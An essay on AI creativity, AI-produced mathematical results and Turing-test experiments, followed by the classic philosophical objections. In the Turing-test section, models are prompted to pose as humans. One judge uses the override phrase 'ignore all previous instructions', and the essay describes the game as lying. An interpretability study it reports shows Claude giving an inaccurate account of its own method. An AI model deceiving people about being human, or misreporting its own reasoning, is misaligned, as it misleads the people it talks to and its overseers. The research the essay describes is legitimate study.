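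### Variety in machine writing

Neither logic nor definitions settle whether a machine can originate anything, so what machines produce has to count as evidence. Psychologists often measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In one test, people name ten words that are as different from each other as possible, and a computer scores them by how rarely the words occur in similar contexts. "Cat" and "thimble" score higher than "cat" and "dog".

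In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared 100,000 people with several language models on this test. GPT-4 scored above the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model, and the top tenth scored higher still. The models also repeated themselves. GPT-4 Turbo included "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its lists, whereas people's most common word, "car", appeared in under 2 per cent of theirs. The models were already old when the paper came out, and the test doesn't measure whether ideas are any good, since a programme that picked nouns at random would probably do well.

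Other studies also found that individual answers were good but varied little. In 2025, Niklas Holzner, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found no significant difference between models and people in creative performance. People who worked with a model did about a quarter of a standard deviation better than people who worked alone, but their ideas as a group were 0.86 of a standard deviation less varied.

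Liwei Jiang and colleagues showed in 2025 that this sameness extends across companies. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. A reader might like the weaver metaphor but would have no way of knowing how many other people had received it.

Weijia Xu and colleagues found that plots converge too, with separate attempts by models often sharing plot elements but rarely reproducing the plots that human authors had written. For example, the researchers gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Kafka, in which a man late for his train asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's version, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In about half of GPT-4's 100 continuations, the policeman told him to take the second left.

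Part of this narrowness comes from how people train and prompt the models. The last stage of training rewards answers that most people like, which favours safe ones. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that asking a model for several answers, each with an estimated probability, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for a single answer. The models could therefore produce more varied writing than they usually did. An interrogator in Turing's game sees only one player's answers and would seldom notice the narrowness, though asking for ten metaphors might reveal it.

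People reading individual works often prefer those written by a machine. In a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, an early ChatGPT model wrote poems in the style of ten famous poets, and people without special knowledge of poetry rated them above the poets' own on most qualities. Porter and Machery thought readers preferred the machine's poems because they were easier to understand. Jefferson had asked for a sonnet written from real feeling, but these readers could not tell whether feeling had produced the poems they read.

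In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked writers from leading creative-writing programmes and several language models to imitate 50 prize-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert judges strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine's imitations. The odds ratio in favour of the machine was about 8 for faithfulness to the author's style and 1.9 for quality, where 1 means no preference.

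This is exploratory creativity in Boden's sense, since it stays within a style that somebody else invented. The experiment doesn't test whether a machine can invent a style worth imitating, which few human writers do.

### An algorithm that nobody suggested

Mathematics gives a clearer test of novelty, because people can check whether a result is right and whether anyone had found it before. 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science, is to decide whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. Each condition offers up to three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". With n unknowns there are 2^n combinations to try, about 10^30 when n is 100.

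Over several decades, better methods had reduced the number of steps. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page last checked in August 2026, the best known method took about 1.307^n steps, or roughly 4 × 10^11 when n is 100. This is a large reduction, but each added unknown still multiplies the number of steps by a fixed amount. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this growth was unavoidable, and many other results in computer science depended on that hypothesis.

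In October 2026 an internal Claude model refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method for solving 3-SAT problems with n variables. The number of steps it takes eventually falls below 1.307^n, 1.01^n and every other c^n with c greater than 1. The method also counts how many combinations satisfy all the conditions, which is a harder problem. The model found the core of the method on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input", or roughly ten million words of working. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and a computer has checked the proof. According to the page that hosts the paper, people understand "some parts" of it.

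Nobody knew how to order a machine to do this, and most experts had believed it could not be done. The method meets any reasonable standard for historical novelty. It also comes closer to transforming a field than anything in the writing experiments, because it removed an assumption on which people had built. But that assumption was a conjecture, and the model worked within ordinary mathematics. The paper's 92 references range from counting problems to the octonions, an eight-component number system. A model at OpenAI independently found a similar result at about the same time. People also often make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, usually because the necessary ideas were already in circulation.

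### The Riemann hypothesis

Human guidance mattered more in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly prime numbers can be spread among the whole numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. He released 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof. Two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed the proof the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

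Alpöge chose the approach, which descends from an argument Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a version of the hypothesis about equations in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round. Stepanov built a polynomial that had every solution of the equation as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root, because the usual test for one involves calculus.

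Alpöge saw how two ideas might combine to get round this in a simplified setting, and he steered the search to a fuller setting that resembled it. Claude then suggested using a long chain of operations called theta lifts to get the effect of repetition. For primes up to X, the chain would have about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. The suggestion astonished Alpöge, and he said the model was well ahead of him by the end. When he released the proof, he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it.

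### Hundreds of solved problems

One or two famous results could be luck, but by the end of 2026 there were far more. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as solved in the previous six months, mostly with AI. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

On 6 October alone, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent of these were full solutions and another 27 per cent covered special cases. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary use of OpenAI's most expensive chatbot subscription.

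AI results in mathematics don't support some people's suspicion that machines are good mainly at searching for examples. Counterexamples made up 21 per cent of OpenAI's 372 results. In djbinder's count of the 300 most-discussed problems, they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Epoch AI's earlier *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of problems that ask for specific constructions, and warns that finding these is only part of research mathematics.

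Mathematicians who read the proofs found both old ideas and new uses for them. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, includes a response from Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found the trick, along with two papers based on it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. In Boden's terms this is combining, and Sauer had done the same when he brought the trick into geometry from its original field. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson also credits the 372 papers with "clever new ideas", which human mathematicians have yet to absorb.

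These results refute the claim that machines do nothing new, if people's ordinary discoveries count as new. They don't show whether machines can pose good questions, because somebody has to ask a question before it can become a famous open problem. Some of the most admired work in mathematics introduced a concept that nobody had been looking for.

### Research without a clear target

Machines have done less well on research problems that nobody has stated exactly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a machine-learning technique. They chose a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and made sure the tested models had never seen it. They then asked the models to find an innovation that would bring a comparable improvement. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the original method's gain, after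 thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

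Most human work also reuses existing ideas, but here the models were measured against the employees and fell short. The gap is closing quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar round, held only weeks earlier, in which the two leading models averaged 65 per cent.

The models' preference for their own work may matter more than their reuse of ideas. In mathematics, a model can use a proof checker to detect failed attempts, so it can try thousands of times and keep what works. No such checker exists for whether a research question is interesting or which of six findings is most important. A model that can't tell its own first idea from a better one has no basis for choosing what to pursue, and a chain of ideas that starts from a poor choice may produce nothing useful, however long it is. This would explain why the same generation of models could refute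 a famous hypothesis and write a mediocre research article. It also suggests that the models' poor judgement is a bigger problem than their shortage of new ideas.

### Who deserves the credit

Someone can accept all these results and still credit them to the engineers who trained the models and the writers whose work they used. Turing answered this objection in 1948 by comparing it to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that the teaching had succeeded, but would not claim the discoveries unless he had told the pupil about them. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing added that if a programme did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

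Turing's rule about teachers leads to different conclusions in different cases. When a model trained on all of a novelist's books imitates the novelist, most of the credit for the style belongs to the books. The same is true of copied research. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals written by AI systems. The experts judged that 24 per cent were paraphrases of existing work or borrowed heavily from it, usually without acknowledgement.

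Sauer deserves credit for the trick that OpenAI's model used, but not for the idea of applying it to those two problems. Anthropic's engineers could not have told the model how the 3-SAT algorithm worked, because they didn't know. None of the 92 works in its list of references contained the whole algorithm, though some contained parts of it. If all the credit belonged to trainers and texts, human mathematicians would also deserve very little, since they too learned from teachers and papers.

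Mathematicians have begun to give machines some credit for research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution.

Credit can also mean praise, and Turing's comparison is weaker in that sense. We praise a pupil for persisting when the work was dull, or for caring about the answer, and it isn't clear that a language model does either. Boden thought that whether a computer could *really* be creative was not a scientific question, because saying yes would partly be a moral decision about how to treat it. An interrogator can't settle that question by reading typed replies, so it doesn't affect whether a machine can do well in Turing's game.

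Turing's rule affects how we describe the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Under it, Alpöge can claim the approach, which he explained to Claude, but not the steps that astonished him. He had also wanted to solve the problem since he was a student, long before there was a machine he could ask for help.

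## What it shows when a machine passes as human in conversation

A machine can prove a theorem and still be recognizable as a machine in small talk, so results in mathematics don't settle whether one can play Turing's game. Experimenters have run the game many times with language models, and questioners often pick the machine as the person. Philosophers have argued since 1949 about how much such a result would show.

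### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) described the first experiments in which a machine did as well as people at the game. Their full report, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 and added longer games.

Each judge typed to two hidden players at once on a split screen, knowing that one was a person and the other a program. After at most five minutes, the judge had to pick the person. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They took turns as judges and hidden players over 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge.

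The programs were two OpenAI models (GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o), Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows a script of simple rules. The language models received a short prompt telling them they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona, an instruction to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which judges picked the machine as the person.

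| Machine | Students | Online volunteers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Judges who cannot tell the players apart will pick the machine about half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona much more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people it played against. This can happen because judges compare each player with their own idea of how people type, and some real people don't fit it. Nobody had coached the human players, and Jones and Bergen suggest that these players might have done as well as the machine if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

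Turing's forecast set a lower mark, requiring the machine to fool judges in only 30 per cent of games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did this overall even without the persona, though not when the students were the judges. But the mark is not very demanding, since ELIZA came within three percentage points of it among the online volunteers. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

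Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, 205 new volunteers and a typical conversation of 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. When the models were given the persona, judges picked GPT-5 as the person in 59 per cent of games and LLaMa in 56 per cent. ELIZA's share fell to 17 per cent. The extra time helped judges identify the weak program, but they still couldn't reliably identify the strong ones.

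A little earlier, in 2025, Sharon Temtsin and colleagues had got a different result. They ran games without a time limit, following Turing's instructions as closely as they could, and all but one of their judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, which may explain the difference, but so may the instructions it received or the time the judges had.

### What the judges asked

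Judges made small talk about personal details, such as the other player's day or job, in 61 per cent of the five-minute games. They asked about opinions, feelings, experiences or humour in half of the games, and asked directly whether the player was human in 19 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing had imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry.

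Small talk hardly tests the abilities that Turing's critics name, because a question like "What did you do today?" has thousands of acceptable answers. A judge who sends four messages is unlikely to find out whether a player can keep to a newly agreed meaning of a word, notice that a joke has two readings, or change its advice as circumstances change. Models in 2025 and 2026 still sometimes did these things badly, so a judge who knew to test for them would probably have been better at identifying the machine.

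Judges were most accurate when they typed something odd, such as random letters or an order to ignore all previous instructions. This strategy came closest to testing Descartes's requirement that a machine answer whatever people say to it. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether odd messages made the models easier to identify or whether good judges happened to send them. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about experiences such as being in love.

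Judges most often explained their choices by a player's style of writing (27 per cent) or how the conversation flowed (23 per cent). Their verdicts tended to be more accurate when they chose a player as the human because the player didn't know something. This fits Turing's expectation that a good player would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego announcement of the results, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

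Jones and Bergen argue that the models didn't pass through superficial tricks alone, because a machine that passes has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. That doesn't follow if the judges rely on superficial signs. A model that leaves out commas and uses slang can seem more human than a careful typist every time, without being better at anything else.

### The same game in Finnish

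A Finnish experiment shows that such signs can badly mislead. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finland because models have seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In earlier imitation games, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country had struggled to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

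Thirty-six people each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, comparing the two answers after every question. They had no time limit, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges (47 per cent) picked the person, 16 picked the model and three were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds, so the experiment doesn't show that Finns can't tell the two apart at all, but it gives no sign that using Finnish made the model easier to detect.

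In 23 rounds, judges said they thought an answer came from a person because it was in colloquial Finnish. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. One judge had asked what advice the players would give to their ten-year-old selves, and trusted an answer that lacked a comma and used a casual verb form over one that recommended buying Bitcoin at eighteen. These judges were relying on writing style, which has usually been the best clue to an impostor in games between people. Judges did somewhat better when they asked about memories and feelings or probed the known weaknesses of language models.

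Bergen had said that models could seem human but might not be able to work out what seeming human takes. Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to the model and asked it to write the persona prompt itself. Without being told how people write, it proposed incomplete sentences, small inconsistencies, forgotten details, some sarcasm and no lists. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped the model.

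Passing in one setting doesn't guarantee passing in another. Segersven and Ilkka Arminen found in 2025 that a model knew climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Segersven and Henttonen therefore treat the game as a test of whether a player can pass as a member of a particular group, and they expect the result to depend on the judges' knowledge of AI as much as on the model.

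### Reading a conversation and taking part in it

Judges who only read a conversation have a harder task than those who ask the questions. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, from writing captions to conversation. A preprint of the same work, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports that people who read finished conversations recognised the human speakers 66 per cent of the time and the machines 47 per cent. The average, about 57 per cent, is not far above guessing.

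Zhang and colleagues also ran a live version, in which each judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges correctly identified the person every time, even when the person tried to sound like a machine. The researchers list several possible reasons. The model sometimes announced that it was an AI or refused a question, talked too easily about advanced science, and struggled to express feelings. When they switched to LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards off and ran 188 more trials, judges sometimes got it wrong, although they did better in longer conversations.

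In several of the tasks, a simple statistical program distinguished machines from humans more accurately than people did. After training on labelled examples, it correctly identified 67 per cent of the machines' remarks and 65 per cent of the humans', given one sentence at a time. The machines' sentences therefore still differed from people's in ways that readers missed. Turing's game depends on the average interrogator, so a machine can pass even when a program can detect it.

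All these models are older than those that solved famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026, so the results probably understate how well a machine could play now. Some researchers no longer think the question is worth asking. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, an article in *Science* that August urged people to stop judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human.

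### Jefferson's sonnet

Jefferson had tried in 1949 to say what more a machine would need. It would have to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. He said that no mechanism could really feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, though it might easily signal these feelings.

Turing called this the argument from consciousness, and replied to it in four steps:

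1. If only felt emotion counts, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking.
2. By the same standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person.
3. So each of us should doubt that anyone else thinks, a position known as solipsism.
4. Nobody lives like that. People follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and could extend it to a machine that converses as well as they do.

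Turing expected most of Jefferson's supporters to give up the argument rather than accept solipsism. He didn't deny that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he thought we could answer the question about the game without solving it.

Jefferson has a reply that Turing didn't consider. I have more evidence that other people feel things than what they say. They have bodies and brains like mine, and they came into the world as I did, so it would be odd if I were the only one with feelings. A machine lacks this likeness, so I can doubt its feelings without doubting everyone's. Turing designed the game to hide this evidence.

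Training on human writing weakens the evidence further. A model that has read millions of accounts of grief can describe grief well whether or not it feels any. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem. It would be stronger evidence of feeling if a machine described feelings without ever having read about them. Conversation is therefore a poor way to find out whether language models feel anything, though this doesn't show that they feel nothing.

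Researchers can test one part of Jefferson's demand, that the sonnet must not come from a chance fall of symbols. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how a version of Claude writes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model had "rabbit" active inside it as a possible rhyme before it began the second line, and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Writing towards an ending chosen in advance is not a chance fall of symbols, though it doesn't show whether the model feels emotion.

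### A machine that looks everything up

The American philosopher Ned Block objected in a 1981 paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, that polite convention might lead us to credit a machine with intelligence it plainly lacks. His example was a machine much like Shannon and McCarthy's dictionary.

Imagine that a team of programmers writes out every conversation of up to an hour in which one side talks sensibly. The machine stores them all. When the judge types a greeting, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with that greeting and prints the next remark. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three remarks and prints the fourth. Because it always searches for the whole conversation so far, it can refer back to earlier remarks or complain that the judge is repeating himself. Block argued as follows:

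1. This machine would be able to reply sensibly to anything.
2. It would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the thinking was done by the programmers.
3. So the ability to reply sensibly is not the same thing as intelligence.

No one could build a machine that stored every possible conversation. With 30 symbols (the letters, a space and some punctuation), there are 30^1000, or about 10^1477, strings of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A thousand characters is also a short conversation, since Jones and Bergen allowed 300 in a single message.

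A machine with a smaller table would store only one reply to each thing the judge might have typed so far. If the judge types half of the 1,000 characters, that still leaves about 10^739 possibilities. Leaving out nonsense would cut this to roughly 2^500, or 10^150, based on Shannon's 1951 estimate that English carries about one bit of information per letter. That is still far too many to store, and the table would have no reply for judges who type random letters.

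Block knew that his machine was impossible in practice. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if we can describe a case that it gets wrong, even if that case could never exist. His argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that talking sensibly is all there is to intelligence, but Turing had offered the game only as a criterion for intelligence, not a definition of it.

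Behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence, just as smoke is good evidence of fire even though someone could produce smoke without one. No real machine can hold Block's table. Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that if a machine of feasible size does well in a long enough test, we can rule out that it has merely stored the answers. The computer scientist Hector Levesque made the same point with sums. A book that listed the answer to every addition of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10^200 entries, so anyone who gets such sums right from a book of ordinary size must have a method for adding.

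GPT-3 is far too small to be Block's machine, so it must work out most replies by some procedure that covers many cases. How much this proves depends on how widely the judge's questions range. A few rules can cover a narrow stretch of conversation, as ELIZA's 23 per cent shows. Four messages of small talk are therefore much weaker evidence than four hours of questions on every subject the judge can think of.

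Block's conclusion also gives a reason to look inside the machine. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 must end in 5. The second part works like a small lookup table, similar to the single-digit sums children memorize. Because the model combined it with the estimate, it didn't need an entry for every sum. When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. A judge who relied on that account would have been wrong about how the model worked.

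### Searle's room

The American philosopher John Searle let programmers give the machine any procedure they liked. His 1980 article *Minds, Brains, and Programs* responded to programs from Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a customer stormed out of a restaurant without paying after his hamburger arrived burnt, such a program could answer that he probably didn't eat it. Some researchers claimed that the programs understood the stories.

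Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to send back, identifying them only by their shapes. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Since a computer also does nothing but handle symbols by rule, he concluded that it doesn't understand either. His later version of the argument runs:

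1. A program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them contents.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

Turing had described the same arrangement in 1948. He called a man following written rules with paper, pencil and rubber a "paper machine", and used one to play chess. He took this to show what a computer could do, whereas Searle asked what the man understood.

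Some critics of Searle replied that the man is only one part of a system, as a processor is part of a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the system reply say that the man would then be running a second mind without sharing its thoughts, which sounds absurd but may only be unfamiliar. To produce one token as GPT-3 does, he would have to do about 175 billion multiplications, which would take about 5,500 years at one a second without sleep. It isn't obvious that we can reliably judge what such a man would understand.

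Others suggested putting the computer in a robot, whose cameras and arms would connect its symbols to real hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. He was right that adding a camera doesn't refute his third premise. But the people who suggested the robot think what matters is how the symbols connect to things outside, and he gave them little reason to abandon that view.

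Another reply concerns a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man operating a vast set of water pipes that copied the brain's connections, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He held that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, as digestion depends on the stomach, but he couldn't say which powers those were. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that, on this view, if surgeons replaced your nerve cells one by one with chips that did the same job, you would at some point stop meaning anything by what you said. You would go on talking exactly as before and deny that anything had changed, so nobody would notice.

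Searle compared a program that simulates understanding to one that simulates a storm, which doesn't get anyone wet. This is a fair warning against confusing a simulation with what it simulates, but simulating some things does produce them. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a chess program makes real moves. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding is more like a storm or a calculation, so the comparison can't settle their dispute.

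None of this threatens Turing's conjecture, because Searle assumes from the start that the room answers as well as a native speaker. Descartes denied that any arrangement of parts could do this, but Searle imagines one made of rules and paper that does, and objects only to saying that it understands. Segersven and Henttonen think that Searle and Block underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. Searle could accept that, since he already grants the room a native speaker's competence.

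### What could count as an answer

Descartes and Searle both say that machines lack something that people have, but only Descartes's objection can be checked by talking to the machine.

| Critic | What machines lack, according to the critic | What could show otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes | fitting replies to whatever people say | conversation |
| Bar-Hillel | the knowledge to choose the right sense of a word | conversation |
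| Block (of his table) | the right way of arriving at replies | examining how the machine works |
| Jefferson | emotions behind the words | a reliable sign of feeling |
| Searle | understanding of the symbols | a theory of how brains produce understanding |

Bar-Hillel and Descartes made claims that a machine could prove wrong, and their objections have lost much of their force as machines improved. Searle imagined a machine that talked brilliantly, so a real one that did so for fifty years wouldn't count against his argument. A machine's failures wouldn't support it either. A chatbot that misses a joke may be badly trained, and Searle's argument applies equally to one that never misses a joke.

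People often slide from saying that a machine can't do something to saying that it doesn't understand what it does. Someone says that a machine could never write a moving poem, reads a machine's poem that moves him, and then says that the machine didn't mean it. He may be right, but his earlier claim was false, and the new one gives no reason to expect the machine to fail at anything else. Supporters of Turing make the opposite mistake if they use GPT-4.5's 73 per cent to argue that it understands what it types, since Searle and Block had both already allowed that a machine could do even better without understanding.

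For some purposes only the behaviour matters. Jones told his university that the game is "about lying for the models", and that they seem very good at it. If a chatbot poses as someone's grandson and asks for money, it makes no difference to the victim whether the chatbot understood the request.
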